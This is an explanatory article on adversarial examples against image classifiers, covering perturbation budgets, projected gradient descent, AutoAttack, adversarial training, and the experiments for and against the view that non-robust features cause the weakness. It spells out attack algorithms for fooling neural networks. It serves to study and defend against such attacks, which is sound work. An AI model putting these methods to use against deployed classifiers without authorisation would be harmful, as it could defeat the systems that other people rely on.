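# Do adversarial examples come from non-robust features? What the attacks that survive adversarial training show

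## What are adversarial examples, and how does adversarial training defend against them?

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as "dog" or "truck". Most classifiers today are neural networks. A network takes in the brightness values of the pixels, passes them through layers of adjustable weights and outputs one score (a "logit") per class. The network predicts the class with the highest logit. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that grows as the network gives the correct class a lower probability.

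An adversarial example is an input altered, within a small, fixed limit, so that a model misclassifies it even though its correct label stays the same. Researchers had built such inputs against spam filters by 2004, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), after finding the same weakness in deep networks. They altered a handful of unrelated photographs so slightly that people could hardly see the change, and a leading image network of the time labelled them all as ostriches.

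Random noise harms a network's accuracy far less than adversarial changes do. On handwritten digits, the same researchers found adversarial changes that reduced a network's accuracy to zero, with a typical change per pixel of about 6% of the brightness range. When they added random noise about sixteen times larger, people could barely read the digits, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly.

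Researchers disagree about why adversarial examples fool networks. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the weakness to networks responding to their inputs in a largely linear way. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes it to non-robust features, which are patterns in the data that predict the label but stop doing so under small changes. If non-robust features are the main cause, training a network on attacked inputs should make it rely less on them, and most attacks should then fail. Some attacks still succeed, and how much this counts against the explanation depends first on how they work and what counts as a success.

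### The perturbation budget

The perturbation budget, ε, limits how much an attacker may change an image. Under the ℓ∞ norm, no pixel value may change by more than ε. Under the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes may not exceed ε.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard of defended models with fixed budgets, which limit how much an attack can change an image. The budgets are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for the larger photographs of ImageNet. Image files usually store brightness in steps from 0 to 255, so 8/255 allows a change of up to eight steps in either direction.

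The two norms allow different attacks. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and changing each by the full 8/255 that the ℓ∞ budget allows gives a change with an ℓ2 length of about 1.7, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. But an attacker under the ℓ2 budget could change a single value by half the brightness range, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids. Researchers chose these thresholds so that the true label should survive any permitted change. Croce and colleagues add that resistance to such small changes is necessary but not sufficient for robustness in a wider sense.

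### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong class. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs the wrong class that the attacker chose beforehand, such as ostrich.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model and can compute how each pixel affects the loss. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the alteration on one model and tries it on another. "Black-box" usually means that the attacker can only send the model inputs and see its outputs. Szegedy and colleagues reported the first evidence of transfer between deep networks. Examples they computed on one digit classifier also fooled others, though the receiving model's error ranged from 2% to 87% depending on the pair. Examples even transferred between networks that shared no training images, which is evidence against the idea that each network's flaws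 are unique to it.

### Projected gradient descent and AutoAttack

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made projected gradient descent (PGD) the usual white-box attack. It is ordinary training turned around: the weights stay still, and the image changes so as to raise the loss. In the ℓ∞ case it runs like this:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
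2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Its sign gives, for each value, whether brighter or darker raises the loss.
3. Move every value by a small step α in that direction.
4. Where a value has now moved more than ε from the original, clip it back to ε. This is the projection.
5. Go back to step 2, for a set number of rounds.

In symbols, with θ for the weights, y for the correct label, L for the loss and Π for the projection:

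xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

A targeted version instead lowers the loss for a chosen class. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step of size ε. For training on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255, so a pixel value that starts at one edge of its permitted range can move most of the way to the other.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst alteration in the budget. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using gradients alone would do much better.

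PGD is somewhat less reliable than hoped. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified two ways it fails. First, its fixed step size works poorly on some models. Second, with the standard cross-entropy loss, the gradient shrinks towards zero as the network's probability for the correct class approaches 1, until the computer rounds it to exactly zero and the attack has no direction to follow. A defence can cause this by multiplying its logits by a large constant, which doesn't change its predictions.

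Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in sequence:

- A version of PGD that halves its step size when progress stalls and then resumes from the best point so far.
- The same algorithm in targeted form, run against nine wrong classes, with a loss that divides the gap between two logits by the spread of the logits, so that rescaling them has no effect.
- An attack known as FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses into another class.
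- Square Attack, a random search that uses only the model's scores and no gradients.

AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed on, and counts an image as misclassified if any of the four succeeds. Croce and Hein used it to retest 49 defended models. In 48 cases the accuracy under attack was lower than the original papers had reported, and in 13 it was lower by more than ten percentage points. One defence kept 89.48% accuracy against the cross-entropy attack and 0% against the targeted one. AutoAttack remains the standard test, and any figure from before 2020 that rests on PGD alone is somewhat suspect.

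### Adversarial training

Standard training lowers the average loss on unaltered inputs. Adversarial training lowers the average of the worst loss that an attacker can cause within the budget. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E₍x,y₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

δ is the alteration, and E is the average over images and their labels. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the training. The trainer takes a batch of images, runs PGD on them against the network's current weights, and updates the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images with their correct labels. The next batch needs new attacks because the weights have changed. Ilyas and colleagues see this as a way to stop a network from using non-robust features, since the attacker can alter any of those features to mislead the network during training.

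The strength of the inner attack matters a good deal. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on one-step attacks at the full budget, the networks learned to resist those attacks but had no resistance to PGD. Network size matters too. Small networks trained against PGD from the start predicted the same class for every input.

Without adversarial training, a white-box attacker can make a model misclassify every input. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), a standard-trained model got 0 of 10,000 answers right under PGD. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues still classified 45.8% of images correctly under 20 steps of PGD. However, it scored 87.3% on unaltered images, compared with 95.2% for the same design after standard training. Such a loss is typical. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 184 adversarially trained models with standard-trained ones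 of the same or a similar design and found average losses of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the dataset and budget.

### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Strictly, robust accuracy is the share of test inputs for which no permitted alteration makes the model misclassify. Computing this is intractable for networks of any useful size, so in practice robust accuracy means the share that the model still classifies correctly under a given attack and budget. Another attack might succeed where that one failed, so measured attack success is a lower bound on the true figure and measured robust accuracy is an upper bound. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) points out that even AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

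The gap can be visible on a single network. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (2026), Al-Najjar and Jelasity attacked a CIFAR-10 model that classifies 92.44% of clean images correctly. An untargeted attack with the cross-entropy loss reduced its accuracy to 70.28%, and a targeted attack, aimed at several wrong classes in turn, reduced it to 67.29%.

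Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack achieves its goal, and here conventions differ. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) counts only inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack. With that convention, and an untargeted attack, the conversion is short. The attack can succeed only on inputs that were right to begin with, and it has succeeded on those that are no longer right:

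attack success rate = (clean accuracy − robust accuracy) / clean accuracy

For the network of Mądry and colleagues, this gives (87.3 − 45.8) / 87.3, or 47.5%. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) instead counts every input misclassified after the attack, including those the model already got wrong before it, which gives 54.2% for the same experiment.

The conversion assumes that an input misclassified before the attack stays misclassified. Some flip to the correct class, and *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) warns that the raw drop in accuracy then understates how often the attack succeeds. The formula also fails for a targeted attack on one chosen class, because an input that lands in some other wrong class lowers robust accuracy without counting as a success.

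With these cautions, the formula can also be used to compare white-box and transfer attacks. Against the same adversarially trained network, a white-box seven-step PGD attack succeeds on about 43% of the initially correct images. The success rate falls to about 26% when the attacker computes the alterations on an independently trained copy with the same defence, and to about 1.5% when the copy had only standard training. So the defended network has largely stopped responding to whatever the standard-trained copy is sensitive to. This fits the feature account, although we can't distinguish a predictive pattern from some other shared sensitivity using the transfer figures alone.

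### A toy example in numbers

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues devised a model of data simple enough to work through by hand. Each label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each of a hundred other features is drawn at random from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with mean 0.3 times the label and variance 1.

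Any one of the hundred has the right sign only about 62% of the time, but a classifier that uses the sign of their average is right about 99.9% of the time. Averaging leaves the mean at 0.3 times the label and shrinks the standard deviation from 1 to 0.1, so the mean is three standard deviations from zero, on the correct side.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.6 can change each feature by up to 0.6. Shifting all hundred features by 0.6 against the label moves the mean of their average from 0.3 on the correct side to 0.3 on the wrong side, and the classifier's accuracy falls to about 0.1%. These features are non-robust in the feature account's sense because they predict the label on clean data, but a change within the budget makes them predict the opposite label.

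The single feature is either +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.6 can bring +1 down to 0.4 but can't change its sign. A classifier that uses only that sign is right 95% of the time, with or without the attacker.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that in this setting, any classifier with clean error δ has robust accuracy of at most 19δ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy. The bound comes from the data distribution, so more training examples would not raise it. The paper also proves that when the hundred features have a slightly higher mean, 0.4 or more, standard training gives a simple linear classifier under 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training produces the classifier with 95% accuracy.

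That 95% classifier has a robust error of 5% and an attack success rate of zero. It gets one input in twenty wrong even without an attack, because the feature it relies on is wrong there. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits robust error into natural error, which is present without any attack, and boundary error, the share of inputs that the model gets right but that an attacker could change within the budget to get a wrong answer. The attack success rate is the boundary error divided by the clean accuracy. Under the convention that counts all inputs, this classifier would have a 5% "attack success rate" even though the attacker changed none of its answers.

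Only the boundary error matters for the feature account. It counts the inputs an attacker can flip, and only those raise the question of whether a defended model still relies on non-robust features. The model's robust accuracy may also be low simply because it lost good predictive patterns without gaining others to replace them. In the toy example, giving up the hundred features lowers clean accuracy by nearly five points.

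## What is the evidence that adversarial examples come from non-robust features?

Training rewards a classifier only for accuracy. If a faint texture that people can't see helps to tell dogs from trucks, training rewards the network for using it, just as it does for using ears or wheels. Ilyas and colleagues build on this observation to argue that adversarial vulnerability is "a direct result of our models' sensitivity to well-generalizing ...". In their account, an attack changes a pattern that really predicts the label, and the network responds to the change as it was trained to.

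An older view is that adversarial examples come from flaws in the trained network, such as overfitting to a limited number of images. A flawed network reacts strongly to some pattern that carries no information about new images, and the attacker exploits that reaction. If this view is right, better training should make networks robust without any special effort, whereas if adversarial examples come from useful features, even a network without flaws would be easy to attack. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), a reply to critics of the original paper, describes that paper's experiments as a way to tell the two explanations apart.

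### What makes a feature useful or robust

The formal definitions cover tasks with two classes, where the label y is +1 or −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. E is again the average over images and their labels, and Δ is the set of changes within the budget.

- A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ. The product y · f(x) is positive whenever the feature's sign agrees with the label.
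- A useful feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if E[ min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ. It must still agree with the label, on average, after the attacker has made the worst permitted change to every image.
- A useful, non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero, but not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0.

By these definitions, each of the hundred weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' toy example has a usefulness of about 0.29 after scaling, and the attacker can lower it to about −0.29.

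Ilyas and colleagues model a classifier as the sign of a weighted sum of features. Standard training gives weight to any feature that correlates with the label, and its loss does not depend on whether the correlation would survive an attack.

They also work out a case in which the fragility comes from the shape of the data. Two classes form Gaussian clouds that differ only in their centres. If the directions vary independently, the most accurate classifier weights each one by the +1 class centre's position along it, divided by the variance. Suppose the centres lie at ±1 in one direction, with variance 1, and at ±0.1 in another, with variance 0.0025. The weights are then 1 and 40, and a point at the centre of the +1 class scores 1 + 4 = 5. Moving the point by 0.2 against its label in the first direction lowers the score to 4.8. The same move in the second direction lowers it to −3, so the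 classifier mislabels the point. The low variance along the second direction makes it both highly informative and fragile.

### Filtering the training images through a robust network

If non-robust features cause the vulnerability, standard training on images without them should produce a robust network. Nobody can delete these features directly, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network as a filter. The network's last hidden layer turns each image into a list of numbers, called the image's representation. The logits are weighted sums of those numbers, so the representation must contain whatever the network uses to classify the image.

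For each CIFAR-10 training image x, they took another training image at random and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps of gradient descent. The aim was to bring its representation as close as possible to that of x:

minimise over z: ‖ g(z) − g(x) ‖₂

Here g maps an image to its representation. They then gave the adjusted image the label of x. The features that the robust network uses should now match those of x. If the adjustment left the other features unchanged, they still come from the random starting image and have no relation to the label.

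The result is the "robust" dataset. The researchers built a "non-robust" dataset in the same way, with a standard-trained network as the filter. Its images mostly resemble the random starting images, so their labels look wrong to a person. The table gives accuracy on the original test images, with attack budgets measured in the ℓ2 norm.

| Training images and method | No attack | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
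|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, standard training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original images, adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Robust dataset, standard training | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Non-robust dataset, standard training | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Standard training on the robust dataset gave 21.85% robust accuracy at a budget where the same method on the original images gave none. Starting the construction from random noise instead of photographs raised robust accuracy to 29.40%. The effect persisted when the new network had a different design from the filter, so the images do not simply encode the filter's weights. Changing only the images reduced the vulnerability, so standard training can't be its whole cause.

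Adversarial training still did far better, at 70.90%. Ilyas and colleagues attribute the gap partly to ordinary overfitting and partly to the constructed images being unlike real ones. At ε = 0.25, the network trained on the noise-based version kept 77.33% accuracy on its own training images, 62.49% on new images built the same way and 48.27% on real test images.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the construction and tested it with ℓ∞ attacks. Their network trained on the robust dataset kept 42.2% accuracy at 3/255, compared with 3.7% for standard training on the original images. At 8/255 it kept only 2.0%, while an adversarially trained network kept 61.6%. Training on the robust dataset therefore gave the network resistance to small attacks but little resistance to larger ones. Some critics read this shortfall as evidence against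 the account.

### Learning from mislabelled images

The better-known experiment goes the other way and tries to leave only non-robust features for a network to learn from:

1. Train a network on the original images by standard training.
2. For each training image, pick a target class.
3. Run 100 steps of PGD, within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, to make the network output the target class.
4. Store the attacked image with the target class as its label.
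5. Train a new network on the stored images by standard training, and test it on unaltered test images with their correct labels.

In one version of the dataset, the target class is random. In the other, it is always the next class in the list, so every dog is labeled "frog" and every truck is labeled "airplane". To a person, both datasets look like ordinary pictures with wrong labels.

If the attacks had exploited quirks of the first network, the second network would have learned those quirks. Those quirks don't help classify unaltered images, so its test accuracy should have been near chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. The table shows the accuracy it reached instead. Restricted ImageNet sorts part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and insects. The last column shows the replication by Crawford and colleagues.

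| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet | CIFAR-10, 2026 replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% | 94.1% |
| Attacked images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% | 62.0% |
| Attacked images, shifted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% | 33.4% |

Accuracy is lower with shifted labels than with random ones, but the shifted-label result is the stronger evidence. With random labels, a robust feature starts out unrelated to the label, but the attack may push it slightly towards the target. A new network could learn that slight correlation and get some of its accuracy from robust features. Shifted labels rule this out, because a dog labeled "frog" still has a dog's ears and muzzle, and a network that learned from those would call test dogs frogs and score below chance.

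Ilyas and colleagues tested which patterns the network relied on. After training on shifted labels, its predictions matched the correct labels of the test images 43.7% of the time and the shifted labels 16.2% of the time. They then rebuilt the dataset by attacking an adversarially trained network instead. A new network trained on this dataset matched the correct labels 5.8% of the time and the shifted labels 65.5% of the time. Attacks on the robust network had evidently put few predictive patterns into the images, so the new network relied on what people can see and learned the shifted labels.

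The experiment also makes up for a weakness in the formal definition. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) showed that mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one gives a feature that the definition counts as useful and non-robust, even though it would be misleading to call it a hidden pattern in the data. If the attacks had worked by flipping such mixtures, only the useless part would have changed. The useful part would still have indicated the original class, so a network trained on the shifted labels would have failed on the test images.

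### Replications and other data

The mislabelled-image result is easy to reproduce. When the journal Distill invited researchers to comment on the paper in 2019, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran independently rebuilt the experiment. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that both were sceptical at first and both found the effect. Nakkiran found it with both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, and none of the commenters reported a failed replication. The 2026 replication nearly matches the original figure for random labels. Its figure for shifted labels is ten points lower than the original, but still more than three times chance.

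In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) extended the random-label experiment to five medical tasks, using small images and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. On microscope images of tissue, the network trained on mislabelled images reached 59.24% accuracy, averaged over the classes, compared with 11% for guessing. On a pneumonia task, accuracy was 81.62%, compared with 50% for guessing. Networks trained this way got almost nothing right under AutoAttack, as expected if they relied on non-robust features. The study has no shifted-label version, so robust features may have helped a little.

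*Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) also supports this account. It proves that, for very wide two-layer networks, adversarial changes contain enough information about the classes for a new network to learn from them, whatever the distribution of the data. The proof does not cover the networks in the experiments above, which are far deeper.

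### Why attacks should transfer

The feature account offers a reason why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Non-robust features are properties of the data, so networks trained on different samples of the same data tend to learn many of the same ones. An attack that flips a shared feature misleads every network that relies on it.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the shifted-label images, which they had made by attacking a ResNet-50, a common image network. The better a design learned from these images, the more often attacks on the ResNet-50 also fooled a network of that design trained in the standard way. This was also true when they counted only attacks that produced the attacker's target class. The account predicts this result, though five designs are a small sample.

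Later results on transfer fit the non-robust-features account less well. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* found that plain PGD attacks transfer weakly between standard-trained classifiers and better among adversarially trained ones. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) also found strong transfer among adversarially trained networks, and attributes it to the networks relying on the same meaningful parts of objects. Attacks did transfer well between standard-trained networks with closely related designs, such as two sizes of the same network. Transfer is therefore good evidence that two networks are sensitive to the same pattern, but that pattern may be one that people can see. Standard-trained networks of different designs may also share fewer non-robust features than the account suggests.

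### Four readings of the claim

"Adversarial examples come from non-robust features" can mean at least four things, and the experiments support some of them much better than others.

- **Non-robust features exist.** The experiments establish this. A network can classify real images well above chance using patterns that a small attack is able to write into a picture.
- **They suffice for attacks.** The evidence here is good for standard-trained networks. Ordinary PGD attacks produced the changes in the mislabelled images, and those changes held enough predictive signal to train another network. One change could contain both a predictive pattern and a quirk of the attacked network, with the quirk doing some of the work. But a quirk of one network would not explain why the attacks transfer.
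- **They are the main cause.** The experiments do not reach this far. It would take a count of how many successful attacks work through predictive patterns, and test accuracy is no such count. A network can learn a pattern that appears in only some of its training images, so 63.3% accuracy is compatible with many of the attacked images containing no useful pattern.
- **They are the only cause.** Ilyas and colleagues never claimed this. A footnote in their paper allows for other causes, and in their reply to critics they call non-robust features "at least partially" responsible.

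Later work often treats non-robust features as the main cause of adversarial examples, as if the experiments had settled it. *Ignition Phase* (2025), which proposes a faster form of adversarial training, describes vulnerability as "primarily attributed" to over-reliance on non-robust features. The original paper's wording partly encourages this reading, since its abstract says that adversarial examples "can be directly attributed" to such features. But the paper defends a more modest claim, that removing every other flaw will not make networks safe from attack as long as they use non-robust features.

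### Non-robust relative to what?

The set of permitted changes, Δ, is part of the definition, so no feature is robust or non-robust in itself. For features that are weighted sums of pixel values, Goh derived the dependence exactly:

robust usefulness = usefulness − ε × sensitivity

A feature's sensitivity is the most that an input change of size 1 can move its value. In the toy example, the average of the hundred weak features has a usefulness of about 0.95 and a sensitivity of about 3.16. With a budget of 0.1, its robust usefulness is 0.63, so the feature counts as robust. Its robust usefulness falls to about zero at a budget of 0.3 and to −0.95 at 0.6. Even the single feature that withstood the attack in that example, with values of +1 and −1, would fail against an attack with a budget above 1.

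Real networks behave as if a larger budget makes more patterns unusable. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard-trained ResNet-50 with adversarially trained versions on 50,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs. The share that the standard network got right and the adversarially trained one got wrong was 7.61% for an ℓ2 training budget of 0.5, 10.00% for 1 and 16.93% for 3. The simplest explanation is that training against larger changes forces a network to give up more of the patterns it would otherwise use, although harder training could also reduce accuracy in other ways. On about 4% of the photographs, only the adversarially trained network was right.

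Mouton and colleagues likewise note that their choice of a budget of 4/255 determines which features count as robust. When they doubled the budget, accuracy from non-robust features alone rose slightly on some medical tasks and fell by more on others, but stayed well above chance.

The feature account is hard to refute because whether a feature is robust depends on the attack budget. Suppose an attack at 16/255 fools a network adversarially trained at 8/255 by altering a visible pattern such as fur texture. If attacks of that size can reverse the pattern across the data, then fur texture is a non-robust feature at 16/255, however meaningful it looks to people. The definition averages over all images, so an attack may still flip a robust feature on a borderline image. Apart from that exception, any predictive pattern that an attack flips is non-robust by definition, so the attack's success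 automatically fits the account. Only attacks that use no predictive pattern, known as adversarial bugs, can count against the claim that non-robust features are the main cause of adversarial examples.

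## Can adversarial examples arise without non-robust features?

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, deliberately built adversarial bugs as part of the Distill discussion, after noticing an ambiguity in the mislabelled-image experiment. PGD follows the gradient towards the target class, so an attack that makes a network classify a dog as an airplane may tint the picture blue, because airplanes usually appear against the sky. A new network can learn from the attacked images that blue goes with "airplane". But the tint may have been a by-product, and a quirk of the attacked network may have been what fooled it.

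### An attack that fools only one network

Nakkiran's attack runs PGD on a different loss:

L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y)

Here f is the attacked network, t is the target class and y is the correct label. The fᵢ are ten networks of the same design, trained on the same images from different random starting weights. The attack lowers this loss by pushing f towards "airplane" while the other ten still predict "dog". A blue tint would mislead all eleven networks, so the attack has to find a change that misleads only f.

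The table compares this attack with ordinary PGD on CIFAR-10, at budgets of 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 2.5 in ℓ2. "Fools a new network" means that a newly trained network outside the original ten also outputs the target class. For the last two columns, Nakkiran trained a network on the attacked images with shifted labels and tested it on unaltered images.

| Attack | Fools f | Fools a new network | Matches correct labels | Matches shifted labels |
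|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Ensemble version, ℓ∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Ensemble version, ℓ2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The ensemble version fools f almost as often as PGD does, but it rarely fools another network. A network trained on its images learns the features people can see, and classifies a test dog as "frog" because the training dogs had that label. It learns nothing that helps it predict the correct labels. Nakkiran concludes that "standard PGD finds features, but bugs are abundant as well".

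Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 and added a random-label version. Networks trained on the bugs reached 11.3% test accuracy with random labels and 7.8% with shifted ones, compared with 62.0% and 33.4% for ordinary PGD images, where chance is 10%. The random-label result is more informative because, with shifted labels, the visible content predicts the training label perfectly, so a network might ignore a faint hidden pattern even if one were present. With random labels, the network has almost nothing else to learn from, and its accuracy was still close to chance.

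They also found that simple image changes usually undo bugs. They attacked test images at 16/255 and then applied the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes used in training. The network still assigned the attacker's class to 95.1% of ordinary PGD images, but to only 3.9% of bugs, and it classified 85.7% of bugs correctly. A pattern learned from the data should survive such changes, since training encourages the network to rely on patterns that do. The researchers caution that the two kinds of attack probably lie on a continuum, and that even the ensemble version may let some predictive pattern through.

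### The reply to Nakkiran

Engstrom and colleagues accepted that bugs exist. This doesn't contradict their claim that fixing bugs would not be enough. They also pointed out that the new result fits their account of transfer. Nakkiran's bugs don't transfer between networks, and networks trained on them learn nothing useful from them, so his dataset falls on the trend line they had found across five network designs.

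The bugs also strengthen the original experiment by serving as a control. Another commenter, Eric Wallace, had suggested that the second network might be copying the first one's behaviour from its labels, as a student network can learn from a teacher's outputs. The bugs also carry the labels that the attacked network gives them, but training on them does not reproduce that network's behaviour on ordinary images, so the attacked images in the original experiment must contain something more than the first network's labels.

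Their answer on the blue tint is less complete. They argue that if PGD only leaked faint features into the images, the second network would have relied mainly on the visible content. Instead, in their shifted-label experiment, it matched the correct labels far more often than the shifted ones. Nakkiran's ℓ2 result agrees, by a narrower margin, but in his ℓ∞ experiment with ordinary PGD the network matched the shifted labels more often, 40.4% to 23.7%. So the second network does not always rely more on hidden features than on visible ones. How readily it learns a pattern is also only indirect evidence of how much that pattern helped fool the first network.

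### Fragile networks from robust data

Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile directions. Each image is all white (every pixel at +1) or all black (−1), with random noise of up to 0.1 per pixel, and 10% of the images have the wrong label. Average brightness separates black from white under any ℓ∞ change smaller than 0.9. He trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels. But changing each pixel by at most 0.01 could flip the network's answer on almost every test image.

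The wrong labels cause this. To fit them, the network must give opposite answers to images that differ only in faint noise, so its output has to change steeply over tiny distances. After one pass through the data, before it had memorised the wrong labels, the network was still robust. Engstrom and colleagues note that the vulnerability does not appear without label noise or overfitting. In this case, better training would remove the vulnerability entirely, as the older view of adversarial examples predicted.

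The example also shows that the formal definition of a feature is too broad, because it admits any function of the image. For any robust feature, one can define a second function that equals it on every image that can occur in the data but has the opposite value just beside each one. This second function is useful and non-robust. Nakkiran calls the definition vacuous because it gives every dataset non-robust features, including the black and white squares. The feature account therefore needs the experiments to narrow this definition. A pattern should count as a feature only if a network can learn it from attacked images and then use it on real ones.

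### Did visible features leak into the mislabelled images?

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured a known weakness of the random-label dataset. Suppose a feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker can shift it by 0.1. With random labels, the feature's average agreement with the label is zero before the attack and 0.1 after it, because the attack nudges every image towards its assigned class. This signal is weak, but a network that learns it will separate real cats from real dogs perfectly. With shifted labels, the agreement is −1 before the attack and −0.9 after it, so a network that relies on the feature will mistake real cats for dogs and vice versa.

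Goh took ten features, one per class, from an adversarially trained linear classifier. Because these features are weighted sums of pixels, he could calculate their robustness exactly instead of estimating it with attacks. He then used each mislabelled dataset to train a classifier restricted to these ten features, and tested it on real CIFAR-10 images. Its accuracy was 23.5% after training on random labels and 6.81% after training on shifted labels.

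So robust features did leak into the random-label dataset, and 23.5% is a lower limit, since a deep network could find robust features that a linear one can't. Goh compares this figure with an accuracy of 88%, but that matches the original result for Restricted ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 network scored 63.3%, so the leak may account for more of its accuracy than his comparison suggests. The shifted-label score is below chance, so the robust features reduced accuracy there. Goh concludes that non-robust features plausibly accounted for most of the accuracy in the shifted-label experiment, and Engstrom and colleagues reply that they designed that version partly to rule out leakage.

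### Features that only supervised training uses

All of these experiments trained networks on labelled images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether non-robust features are useful to networks trained by three methods that don't use labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same image. Masked image modelling hides patches of an image and trains the network to fill them in. Diffusion training adds noise to an image and trains the network to remove it.

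They built robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 by filtering images through a network, as Ilyas and colleagues had done, and trained networks on each version with each method. They then trained a linear classifier on each network's outputs. The table shows each classifier's accuracy as a fraction of what the same method achieves on the original images.

| Training method | Robust dataset | Non-robust dataset |
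|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Contrastive | 0.791 | 0.433 |
| Masked image modelling | 0.896 | 0.307 |
| Diffusion | 0.831 | 0.512 |

On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the non-robust dataset gave 0.645 with supervised training and between 0.074 and 0.141 with the other methods. Li and colleagues compare non-robust features to a backdoor, a meaningless mark added to the training images of one class. The mark predicts the label but isn't a real property of dogs or trucks. They see non-robust features as shortcuts specific to one way of training.

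The results support a weaker conclusion. When a network fills in missing patches of a mislabelled dog picture, representing the visible dog helps it far more than representing a faint pattern on top. Its low score may show only that it discarded the pattern, which could still predict the label. The original definition requires only that a feature predict the label, and it was meant to explain attacks on classifiers trained with labels.

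Networks trained without labels also learn non-robust features of their own. Li and colleagues extracted these features from a contrastive network and made training images from them. Training on these images gave 60.0% accuracy with the contrastive method and 18.7% with supervised training. This suggests that the data contain many non-robust features and that the training method determines which ones a network uses.

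If so, attacks should transfer poorly between training methods. Attacks did transfer poorly between supervised and contrastive networks of the same design, though they transferred well between supervised networks of three different designs. In a related test, an attack on the contrastive loss lowered classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%, while an attack on the classification loss lowered it to 0.8%. The researchers acknowledge that the divide is not absolute. A simplified contrastive attack, which only pushes an image's representation away from its starting point, lowered accuracy to 33.2%.

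### Why robust datasets do not make networks robust

Li and colleagues also used AutoAttack to retest the robust dataset, whose partial success Ilyas and colleagues had measured with PGD. In the version published in 2023, accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 fell from 15.7% under PGD to 3.7% under AutoAttack, which suggested that the robustness was mostly illusory.

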